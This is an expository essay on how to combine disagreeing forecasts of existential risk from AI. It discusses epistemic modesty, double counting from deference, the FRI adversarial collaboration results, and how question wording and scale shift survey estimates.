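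Suppose each friend in the restaurant example gets sums like this right 90% of the time, and a wrong answer is equally likely to be any of ten other amounts. You have worked out $43.

| Your friend's answer | Chance that $43 is right |
|---|---|
| Not yet known | 90% |
| $45 | 48% |
| $43 | 99.9% |

If you and another person separately calculate $43 from the same bill, and each of you is 90% confident, you should both become more than 90% confident once you learn that you agree. Averaging your probabilities would leave you both at 90%. Easwaran and colleagues call this effect synergy. It doesn't require separate evidence, since you both saw the same bill. Your agreement is informative because two people working separately would rarely make the same mistake.

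If two experts have read the same papers on AI and each concluded that the papers support a 3% risk, their agreement is a reason to think that 3% is the correct reading, and so a reason to stay at 3%. In that case, only separate evidence of the kind discussed in the previous section would justify moving further from 50%. If their doubts were instead mostly about their own reasoning, they should both move further from 50% when they find that they agree. Christensen gives the example of a doctor who is 97% sure of a dosage and finds that a colleague is 96% sure of the same one. The doctor is mainly worried that she has made a slip, so the colleague's answer should remove most of her doubt.

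### How modest should a forecaster be?

Gregory Lewis, a doctor who writes for the effective altruism community, argues for a demanding version of Hinton's practice in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017). He thinks people should adopt the balance of opinion among those at least as well placed to judge as they are, giving their own view no more weight than anyone else's in the group. An outsider who consulted ten equally good forecasters would give each of them one tenth of the weight. If you are one of the ten, you should do the same, because a forecast isn't more likely to be true just because it's yours.

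It is hard to say whether Hinton was this modest. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a mean of 16.2%, which is inside his range. If he had treated himself as one more respondent and taken the arithmetic mean, he would have ended up there, and his own 50% would hardly have changed the result. But the survey's median was 5%. If he took that as the general opinion and used an arithmetic mean to reach 15%, he must have given his own view about 22% of the weight, far more than one respondent in a thousand would get. Hinton was speaking of people he knows, not of a survey, so neither calculation shows what he did.

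A forecaster who defers to others also has to decide whom to defer to. Deferring to the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament would give a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while deferring to the tournament's domain experts would give 3%. The surveyed researchers' figure is 5%, for a somewhat broader question. Choosing between them means deciding whether a good short-term forecasting record matters more than knowledge of AI, which is already a large part of the dispute.

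Yudkowsky argues against modesty in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). His main example is the Bank of Japan, whose monetary policy he and several economics bloggers thought was far too tight. A modest person would have deferred to the bank. Yudkowsky argues that the people setting its policy had little to gain personally from getting it right, so their authority was weak evidence that the policy was right. The bank loosened its policy sharply in 2013, and he regards the economic improvement that followed as support for the critics. He thinks we should ask whether an institution rewards people for being right before we defer to it.

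He also answers the objection that cranks feel just as sure as people who do know better. A person who is dreaming usually can't tell that she is dreaming, but it doesn't follow that a person who is awake can't tell that she is awake. Similarly, that incompetent people misjudge their own competence doesn't show that everyone does.

A defender of modesty can reply that we remember the amateurs who beat the experts and forget the far larger number who only thought they had. People can find out which group they belong to by recording their disagreements with experts and checking who turned out to be right. That works for monetary policy, where the results come in after a few years, but it can't yet work for human extinction. Whether someone can justify an extreme view about extinction therefore depends heavily on the argument about modesty. Yudkowsky's own forecast is close to 100%, far above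 the median of any expert group surveyed so far, and he could hardly keep it if he accepted Lewis's rule.

### How deference leads to double counting

Even if each person is right to defer to others, their published forecasts become harder to combine. Suppose four people read the evidence on their own. Eva's estimate is 40%, and Finn, Greta and Hugo each estimate 10%. Eva publishes first. The others then publish in turn, each averaging their own estimate with all the forecasts already published.

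| Forecaster | Own reading | Published forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Eva | 40% | 40% |
| Finn | 10% | 25% |
| Greta | 10% | 25% |
| Hugo | 10% | 25% |
| Average | 17.5% | 28.75% |

The published forecasts average 28.75%, while the four people's own readings of the evidence average 17.5%. Eva's share of the average rises from a quarter to 62.5% when the published forecasts are used, because Finn, Greta and Hugo had already included her opinion in theirs. The published forecasts also make it look as if three people reached 25% separately, when none of them thinks the evidence alone supports that figure.

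If Hugo had published first, the same process would have pulled the average down, because early forecasts influence all the later ones. If only some people defer, those who don't will have too much influence. For example, *The Economics of p(doom)* lists Yann LeCun's forecast as 0%. Averaging that with Hinton's own 50% gives 25%, while averaging it with 15%, the middle of Hinton's adjusted range, gives 7.5%. But Hinton's adjusted range already takes account of people who think the risk is low, presumably including LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him. The second average would then count LeCun's opinion twice, once directly and once through Hinton.

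Lewis's solution is to separate what someone believes "by my lights" from what she believes "all things considered". People pooling forecasts need the first number, so that each person's reading is counted only once. Someone making a decision alone can use the second. Most lists of p(doom) estimates can't be averaged safely because the estimates aren't labeled as one kind or the other.

If Finn raises his forecast because Eva gives him an argument he hadn't considered, he is still reporting his own reading of the evidence, but if he raises it only because Eva is clever and has a higher forecast, he is deferring. In practice, most people who have spent years talking to others about AI would struggle to say how much of their forecast came from their own reading and how much from deference. Forecasters may also distort their public forecasts on purpose. A forecaster who knows that readers will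 move only part of the way toward her can move them further by exaggerating.

### What happened when the two sides talked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave prizes for good arguments, so participants had a reason to change one another's minds. But according to Karger and colleagues, neither the experts nor the superforecasters materially moved the other side's views in four months of debate. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023) reports "minimal convergence of beliefs".

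When the results came out in July 2023, some readers thought the debate had been too shallow. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about extinction from AI, and that a few months of discussion among a dozen other topics wasn't enough to absorb them. FRI had already run a smaller, more intensive project that April and May, which helps to test this criticism. The running example's 0.1% and 25% come from that project. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what would change their minds.

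The project had 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the earlier tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, had recommended many of them. The sceptics first read a series of essays arguing for concern. Over eight weeks the two sides argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. On these calls they had to summarise each other's views before looking for questions that might settle the dispute.

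In a podcast interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger estimates that people spent 50 to 100 hours on the project. The written report gives a range of 25 to 100 hours, with a median of 80 for the sceptics and 31 for the concerned group. The table shows their forecasts of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100.

| Group | Time | Mean | Median | Range |
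|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | Start | 0.54% | 0.10% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Sceptics | End | 0.46% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | Start | 28.4% | 25% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned | End | 23.8% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth in percentage points but by only 8% in log odds. The groups' odds differed by a factor of 333 at first and by a factor of 208 afterwards. The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so it isn't clear that they became more worried as a group. Five of them raised their forecasts and four lowered them, excluding one who corrected a typing error.

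The small convergence between the groups was partly a reaction to the news. Six people in the concerned group moved toward the sceptics by lowering their forecasts, and nobody in that group raised one. Three of the six said they had changed their minds because governments were responding to AI risk more seriously than they had expected. GPT-4 had come out in March 2023, and public concern grew quickly while the project was running. Only one of the six gave a reason that sounds like the result of a debate, which was a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared.

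Both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, which Rosenberg and colleagues consider moderate evidence against the idea that the groups had simply failed to engage. Karger says in the interview that he knows of no evidence that 1,000 hours would have brought agreement. But the choice of participants made agreement unlikely. The organisers wanted people who disagreed strongly, and they took the sceptics from a tournament whose participants had already had four months to be persuaded. A group of undecided people might have moved much more.

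Changing one's mind is also fairly rare in such projects. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* covers disputes in which the opponents could run an experiment together. When scholars were asked whether the collaboration had shifted their own or their opponent's beliefs, about 34% reported some change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated.

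### Why no question was likely to settle it by 2030

The participants and organisers proposed about 250 cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's forecasts of catastrophe. They wanted questions that would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to reduce the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

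The expected change is so small because the sceptics thought this finding was very unlikely. Karger says that they gave it about a 1% chance, and that it would raise their forecast of catastrophe tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. In the other 99% of cases, their forecast would fall only to about 0.09%, because the two possible forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, have to average out at the original 0.1%.

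The two groups would also often have needed different evidence to change their minds. The concerned participants' best questions were mostly about whether researchers would learn to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, while the sceptics' best questions were mostly about lethal technologies and whether AI systems would actually seek power.

One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people would see such a change as a sign that their peers had learned something important. That is sensible for each person, but it means that forecasts within a group aren't fully independent. If a few respected members changed their forecasts, others might follow, and the double counting described above would make it look as if many people had reached the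 new view independently.

### Where the two groups nearly agreed

Both the sceptics and the concerned group thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. The sceptics' median was 90% and the concerned group's was 88%, so the sceptics didn't think advanced AI was impossible or far away.

The sceptics and the concerned group also gave similar forecasts for the next 1,000 years. The question covered extinction caused by AI, a drop of at least half in the human population, and a collapse in people's reported well-being. The median chance that at least one of these would happen was 30% among the sceptics and 40% among the concerned group. Their odds differed by a factor of about 1.6, compared with several hundred for existential catastrophe by 2100.

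This question changed both the length of time and the range of bad outcomes, so it can't show how much each contributed. Other answers suggest that time matters a great deal. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Keeping the 2100 deadline but making the outcome somewhat less extreme didn't bring the groups nearly as close. The sceptics' median probability of AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period was 1%, and the concerned group's was 32%.

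Experts and superforecasters show no such divide over much smaller disasters. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed both groups on the chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing at least $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median forecast was 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters. A superforecaster who thinks extinction is unlikely may therefore still expect AI to do serious harm. Several sceptics in the 2023 project described their own forecasts as alarmingly high, and one argued that a 1% chance of losing most of humanity calls for the same policies as a 25% chance.

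The groups seem to be divided by how they think about large changes in general. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to other large animals when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics thought were a poor guide to the future.

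### What a lasting disagreement implies for a compromise

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarises a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann that makes the failure to converge look strange. If two rational people start with the same prior, and their rationality and current probabilities are common knowledge between them, those probabilities must be the same.

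The theorem doesn't imply that they will meet in the middle. In Toby Ord's card game, A and B both gave C a 50% chance of winning. If they then hear each other's numbers, each treats the other's forecast as a clue to what the other has seen. Both can then work out that C has the king, and they move to 100%.

People who still disagree after a full discussion must therefore fail one of Aumann's conditions. They may have started from different priors, or at least one of them may reason badly or doubt that the other reasons well. *The Unilateralist's Curse* notes that the assumption of identical priors is especially doubtful in practice. Different priors also fit well with the different starting points that Rosenberg and colleagues describe.

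On one reading, a lasting disagreement strengthens the case for compromise. The two groups have heard each other's arguments, so neither can assume that the other would change its mind if it were better informed. Able people have reached opposite conclusions from much the same evidence, and a participant should admit that she could easily have joined the other side. Hardly anyone changed their forecast, so the final forecasts also reflect little deference to the opposing side, and averaging them would count few opinions twice.

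The other reading is that compromise can't resolve this kind of disagreement. Averaging works well when forecasts differ through random error, and other methods can help when each forecaster holds information that the others lack. Eight weeks of discussion should have reduced both the error and the gaps in information. If the remaining disagreement comes from different starting points, a forecast of 12% represents neither starting point, and no argument from either side supports it. Elga himself thought that the equal-weight view often has little force in disputes like this. When two people disagree about many connected questions, each has reason to doubt that the other is a peer on the subject, so the first step of the equal-weight argument fails.

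The second reading is more convincing as advice to the participants. A sceptic who distrusts long theoretical arguments has no reason to move halfway toward a forecast that depends on one, unless she comes to doubt that distrust. The first reading is more convincing for an outsider who can't tell which starting point is better. She is in the situation Alex Mennen described, where one of two models is sound and nobody knows which, so she has reason to use the arithmetic mean. The final medians of 0.12% and 20% have an arithmetic mean of about 10%, down from 12.55% before the two months of debate. The geometric mean of odds fell only from 1.8% to 1.7%. Both changes are much smaller than the gap between the two averages.

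## How far do the wording and scale of a question move the answers?

A compromise between 0.1% and 25% makes sense only if those numbers reflect what each side believes, but part of any number may come from how the question was asked. In one survey, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI fell by a factor of about 600,000 when researchers asked the question differently. The odds given by the sceptics and the concerned group in the running example differ by a factor of only 333.

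### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward a number they have just seen. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) with a wheel of fortune numbered from 0 to 100 and rigged to stop at 10 or 65. After watching it spin, participants said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below the number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy didn't reduce the difference.

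In another experiment, Tversky and Kahneman gave people five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 512 for 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8, and 2,250 for the same numbers in reverse order. People probably multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upward too little. The right answer is 40,320, so the average of the two medians would still have been far too low.

The anchoring effect has held up well. Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated four anchoring questions with about 6,300 people as part of Many Labs, a project that retested well-known findings in psychology. All four showed the effect, and more strongly than the original study had. In one, people estimated the distance from San Francisco to New York after reading either that it is more than 1,500 miles or that it is less than 6,000 miles. Both statements are true, so people could reasonably treat them as hints,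 unlike a number from a wheel of fortune. A list of example risks in a survey about AI could teach people what small probabilities look like, or it could only suggest what size of answer the researchers expect.

### Percentages and odds

FRI ran a survey of 912 college graduates alongside its 2022 tournament. They came largely from the UK and the US, according to a post Bridget Williams wrote with the institute. They first gave their estimates as percentages. FRI then surveyed the same sample again, showing them ten examples of known probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning, and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president, and asking them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

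| Human extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as 1 in X, with examples | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 times |
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 times |

Few people would think of typing 0.0000033%, which is 1 in 30 million as a percentage. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggests that we usually see percentages for events with a 5% to 95% chance, such as an election win, and odds for very unlikely events, such as a lottery win. Each format may therefore bring a different range of numbers to mind.

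The result doesn't show that the lower estimates are more accurate, because the percentage scale may have raised the first answers and the examples may have lowered the second ones. Finding a compromise between the two sets of answers is no easier than finding one between two people's forecasts. For extinction from AI, the arithmetic mean of the two medians is 1%, while the geometric mean of odds is about 1 in 38,000.

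FRI changed the format and the examples at the same time, so the survey can't show which mattered more. Another reader proposed a test to separate them. One group would see the chances of rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning. The other would see odds for much more common events, such as 1 in 6 for rolling a five and 1 in 100 for dying in a car accident. If only the first group gave very low estimates, the rare examples would be responsible. If only the second did, the odds format would be.

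There is some evidence that the examples matter. In the September 2024 interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, FRI's research director says that the institute later removed the lowest examples and asked members of the public again, and that several people chose the lowest number that remained. Their answers show that they rank extinction from AI below everything else on the list, but not how far below.

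People can have the same trouble with percentages. Karger recalls a podcast in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about extinction from AI and put the chance at about 15%. That is five times the median forecast of the tournament's domain experts. Someone who hears only the number would think she was among the people most worried about AI.

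Examples can also improve an estimate. Karger asked his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, how likely an American is to die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. When he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she reasoned that stings probably kill more people and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. Karger put the right answer at around 1 in 50,000. FRI was running a larger experiment of this kind, and results from the first few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate estimates of low probabilities. Researchers can check estimates of sting deaths against records, but to apply the findings to human extinction, they would have to assume that the best way of asking about stings is also the best way of asking about AI.

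At the time of the interview, FRI had not repeated the test with experts or superforecasters. An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on both groups. Most of the experts had already formed views about the risks, and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. One of the sceptics in the 2023 project began at 0.0000001%, so the percentage format doesn't always keep people from giving tiny numbers. But an effect much smaller than the one on the public could still matter. If the experts' median fell by a factor of 1,000, it would drop from 3% to 0.003%.

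Simply listing AI as an option can change how often people choose it. In 2024, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked about 1,450 British adults to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. It estimated that 9% of the British public would name AI. In a 2023 poll by the polling company YouGov, which offered a list of causes, about 17% chose AI. The pattern reversed for climate change, which 58% named unprompted and 38% chose from the list. People gave fewer answers in the YouGov poll, which should have lowered the figure for every cause, so the higher figure for AI is more striking. Without a list, some people may not have thought of AI as a cause of extinction, and others may have thought of it but worried about sounding silly.

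### Years, probabilities, tasks and occupations

AI researchers know far more about the technology than the public does, but the wording of a question affects their answers too. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the full results of the 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered. One question was about high-level machine intelligence, which the paper defines as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

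Half of the respondents received three probabilities, 10%, 50% and 90%, and said how many years it would take to reach each one. The other half received three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and gave the probability that such machines would be possible by the end of each. Respondents were assigned to the two halves at random, so their answers should have been similar. But the 50% point was 17 years away for people who gave years and 34 years away for people who gave probabilities.

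Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they give both equal weight. Their headline forecast, a 50% chance by 2047, is therefore already a compromise between the answers to two versions of the question. The compromise helps if one version makes people expect the technology too early and the other too late. If both versions bias the answers in the same direction, the average will be off in that direction too.

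The survey also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet in every round, the researchers expected all occupations to be automated decades later than all tasks. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) notes that the 2016 survey worded the two questions to be logically equivalent.

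| Survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues can't explain the gap, but they mention several differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Some people may also have imagined employers actually replacing workers, although the instructions said to consider only what was feasible.

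The wording can determine whether researchers seem to have changed their minds. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) compares the answers of 49 people who answered surveys in both 2016 and 2019. Overall, their forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076. The change was statistically significant among people who gave probabilities for fixed years (p = 0.03), but not among those who gave years for fixed probabilities (p = 0.86).

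### Four questions about very bad outcomes

The 2023 survey asked about the worst outcomes in four ways. Each respondent received at most one of the first three questions in the table, and nearly everyone received the fourth.

| Question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
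| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", assuming that it exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so the third question should have had a lower answer than the first. Instead, its median was twice as high and its mean was 3.2 points higher. The difference between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The 2022 survey found the same pattern with other respondents. Naming a way for the disaster to happen may make it easier to imagine and therefore seem more likely.

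The fourth question has the lowest mean of the four, although we might expect it to have the highest, because it covers extremely bad outcomes in general and assumes that the technology exists. The format may be responsible. People had to divide 100% among several outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, so giving more probability to disaster meant giving less to something else, whereas the other questions asked for a single number.

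The choice between median and mean matters as much as any of these differences in wording. The 1,321 answers to the first question had a median of 5% and a mean of 16%, and either figure is a fair report of them. The middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points, the same width as a range from 1% to 20%.

A median can also exaggerate a difference. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median can jump from one to the other when only a few answers change. On the three questions about extinction or disempowerment, 41% to 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and the median was 10% only where more than half did. So the question about losing control had twice the median of the first question, although its mean was only a fifth higher.

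### A Harvard audience

The highest figures come from the Harvard audience whose typical member arrived with an estimate between 40% and 60%. The audience attended a talk in March 2026 by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Yudkowsky's co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with a moderator, Greg Kestin, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares and Kestin wrote themselves, compares 89 people's answers before and after the event.

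The median moved from the 40–60% option to the 60–80% option, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people didn't change their answers. Of the 35 who did, 29 chose a higher option and 6 a lower one. People who had heard only a little about the subject moved most, with nine of the 15 raising their estimates and none lowering them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

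Respondents answered the same question twice, so its wording can't explain the rise. The arguments may have persuaded people, but some may also have felt they were expected to give a higher answer after the talk. There was no comparison group that skipped the talk. The sample was also small and self-selected. About 180 people chose to attend an evening event with an alarming title, and only half of them answered both surveys.

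The starting level is harder to interpret. Kestin and Soares adapted the first question in the table above, on which AI researchers had a median of 5%. But they told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", which removes one of the main reasons for expecting things to go well. They also replaced the blank space for a number with seven options:

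- under 5%
- 5–20%
- 20–40%
- 40–60%, labelled "roughly a coin flip"
- 60–80%
- 80–95%
- above 95%

The typical answer before the talk was the middle option. Some people may have chosen it because they thought the chance was about even, and others because it was in the middle or because they had no idea.

These options also hide most of the disagreement this report is about. Kestin and Soares replaced each option with its midpoint in their calculations, so a sceptic at 0.1% would count as 2.5%, and a concerned forecaster at 25% would count as 30%. The two forecasters' odds would then differ by a factor of about 17 instead of 333. In an email quoted by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, the psychologist Barbara Mellers says that scales with too few categories make geopolitical forecasts less accurate, especially those of the best forecasters. One of her co-authors adds that precise numbers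 helped especially with very rare events.

### Why these answers cannot simply be averaged

Someone who collects estimates of p(doom) might put all of the following numbers on one list.

| Event | Deadline | Group | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | Superforecasters | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | Domain experts | 3% |
| Extinction or severe disempowerment caused by AI | None | AI researchers, 2023 | 5% |
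| The same, with AI companies largely unimpeded | None | Harvard audience, before the talk | 40–60% |
| Extinction, loss of half the population or a collapse in well-being, caused by AI | Next 1,000 years | Sceptics, 2023 project | 30% |

Averaging this list would mix differences of opinion with differences between questions. One person could give very different answers without contradicting herself. Suppose Ines gives a 1% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and 5% to either extinction or permanent loss of human control by then. Without a deadline, the second figure rises to 10%, or to 20% if nobody restrains AI companies. The average of her four answers is 9%, which isn't her answer to any of the questions. If four surveys each put a different one of these questions to a different person who shared her views, their results would look like a serious disagreement.

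We could first convert the answers to a common question, but this requires assumptions the forecasters may not share. To change the deadline, for example, we might assume that the risk is the same every year. The domain experts' 3% by 2100 would then imply 1.1% by 2050, which matches their forecast, but also 0.31% by 2030, which is about 16 times their forecast. For superforecasters, the same assumption gives 0.14% by 2050, more than four times their forecast of 0.03%. Both groups thought most of the danger would come later.

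Removing an assumption is just as difficult. Suppose two people each give a 10% chance of extinction if high-level machine intelligence arrives by 2100, and neither sees any risk from AI otherwise. If one thinks it is 90% likely to arrive by then and the other thinks 20%, their overall forecasts are 9% and 2%. Readers can't calculate either overall forecast from a survey that reports only the 10%.

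A percentage reported as the probability of an event is sometimes the answer to a different question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which describes a panel of experts who forecast AI progress, originally reported a 23% probability that AI would follow a "rapid" scenario by 2030. But the question had asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that this scenario was the closest match, and the average answer was 23%. An expert could give that answer while being certain that most of the panel would choose another scenario. The institute corrected its report after a reader pointed out the mistake.

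The running example avoids these mismatches because both groups forecast the same event, existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, in the same project. We can therefore average 0.1% and 25% without converting either. But if the way FRI asked the question pushed both groups' answers up or down, it also moved their average in that direction.

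## When is a moderate forecast a mistake?

A forecast is falsely moderate if it is nearer the middle than the forecaster's evidence supports. Forecasters often move their own answers toward the middle because a middling number feels safe to state or fair to both sides. The wording of a question can also move people's answers without their noticing.

A forecast of 50% can be honest if the forecaster has no better information. A forecast of 12% is falsely moderate if the forecaster picked it to avoid taking sides when their evidence points to 0.1% or 25%. One way to tell the difference is to check whether the number changes only in response to new evidence. It should not change because the scale has a new midpoint, or because someone joins with a more extreme opinion but nothing new to say.

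### Answering 50% to mean "I don't know"

Surveys that ask for the chance of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, tend to get too many answers of exactly 50%. Two studies in *Fifty-fifty=50%?* (Fischhoff and De Bruin, 1999) found this surplus when people had to supply their own number, but not when they got a scale with explicit options. Fischhoff and De Bruin concluded that some people write 50% because they are thinking of the phrase "fifty-fifty", which they use to mean that they have no idea.

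Later work supports this reading. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked 1,020 people to judge their chances of living or dying in the next ten years and to say whether they had given a good estimate or didn't know. People who answered 50% were more likely than others to explain that they had no idea or that no one can know. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?*, looked for a way to redistribute the surplus 50% answers. When people who answer 50% because they don't know mark a numbered line instead of filling in a blank, they seem to choose points all over it, so their 50% doesn't stand for one particular lower or higher estimate.

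*Measuring Subjective Probabilities* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2018) reports the largest test, a randomised experiment with 5,366 people in the Netherlands. Participants answered eighteen questions about their health, such as how likely they were to catch flu. Some typed a number and others clicked on a line from 0% to 100%. The line reduced the share of 50% answers by 10 percentage points. Much of that drop occurred because the computer recorded clicks to two decimal places, so a click near the centre could count as 50.37%. Rounding the answers to whole numbers reduced the drop to 4 points. The answers on the line matched people's health and behaviour at least as well as the typed ones did.

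In a survey about a rare event, a few answers of 50% from people who had no estimate can account for most of the mean. Offering a scale may not help if people with no estimate are drawn to its middle option, as some of the Harvard audience may have been to "roughly a coin flip".

A 50% forecast properly expresses having no idea when we have no more reason to say yes than no. Scott Alexander's example in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* is whether bloxors are greeblic, where both words are invented. But we know a good deal about what "extinction" and "AI" mean. If we treated every question about AI as a coin flip, we would give 50% to extinction, 50% to permanent human disempowerment without extinction, and 50% to a future in which people stay in control. These probabilities add up to 150%, but only one of the outcomes can happen, so the total can't exceed 100%.

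### Doubting one's own reasoning

People who do have an estimate may still pull it toward the middle if they doubt how they reached it. In *Cognitive Uncertainty*, Enke and Graeber (2023) measured this doubt in experiments with more than 3,000 participants. In one task, a computer chose between two bags of red and blue balls, showed participants one or more balls from the chosen bag, and asked how likely it was to be bag A. Participants knew how often the computer chose each bag and how many balls of each colour each bag held. They then said how certain they were that the best possible answer lay within one percentage point of their own.

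Suppose the computer chooses bag A 10% of the time, 90 of the 100 balls in bag A are red, 90 of the 100 in bag B are blue, and the ball it shows is blue. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it came from bag A is 1.2%. Someone who isn't sure how to do the sum may reason her way to a low number and then settle on something less alarming. In Enke and Graeber's model, the average answer is

λ × right answer + (1 − λ) × default

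where the default is what the person would say without thinking, and λ is the weight she gives to her own reasoning. With a default of 50% and a λ of 0.8, she would say 11%.

In Enke and Graeber's experiments, people who were less certain of their reasoning gave answers closer to 50:50, whether the right answer was high or low. When the task was made harder by writing the numbers as algebraic expressions, people became less certain and their answers moved even closer to 50:50. The same thing happened with stock market forecasts, where people had to recall and interpret what they already knew.

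If the formula applied to the running example, a small weight on a 50% default would hide most of the disagreement. With a λ of 0.9, a sceptic whose reasoning led to 0.1% would say 5.1%, and a concerned forecaster whose reasoning led to 25% would say 27.5%. Their odds would differ by a factor of 7 instead of 333. The sceptic's answer would nearly match the 5% median of the surveyed AI researchers. Nobody has shown that the researchers' 5% arose this way, and their default may be far from 50%. But a 5% answer from someone unsure of her reasoning could come from a much lower private estimate.

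Moving an uncertain estimate toward a default can be rational. Statisticians do something similar when they combine a noisy measurement with what they knew beforehand. The mistake is to use 50% as the default only because it is the middle of the scale. In the bag example, anyone unsure how to use the blue ball should fall back on 10%, the rate at which the computer chooses bag A.

### Too little movement on strong evidence

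A forecaster can also change her mind too little. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, showed participants a card from one of two decks and asked which deck it came from. The card was weak evidence when the decks differed only slightly and strong evidence when they differed greatly. Participants adjusted their beliefs too much after weak evidence and too little after strong evidence. The economists found the same pattern in betting and financial markets, and they suggest that people have only an imprecise sense of how informative evidence is.

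An exaggerated example shows the effect on a forecast of 1%. Suppose someone doubles her odds whenever she hears worrying news about AI.

| What the news should do to her odds | Correct new forecast | Her new forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply them by 1.1 | 1.1% | 2% |
| Multiply them by 50 | 34% | 2% |

A reaction to news can look moderate and still be a mistake. A forecaster who follows the news every day may overreact to an ordinary headline and hardly react to a decisive one in the same week.

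Professional analysts also make forecasts that are too moderate. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence*, checked 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports against what happened. The analysts were good at telling likely events from unlikely ones, but they gave less extreme probabilities than their record justified. They were more underconfident on harder questions and on questions that mattered more for policy. They rarely gave probabilities between 40% and 60%, and their forecasts were usually on the correct side of 50% but not far enough from it.

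Analysts may be underconfident because they get more blame for a confident forecast that fails than credit for one that succeeds, especially when ministers are reading. Someone who is asked in public about human extinction faces similar pressure. But Mandel and Barnes could identify the underconfidence only because they knew the outcomes. It doesn't follow that a person who privately gives extinction a 5% chance has grounds for 1% or 20%.

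### Why the midpoint between two speakers isn't evidence

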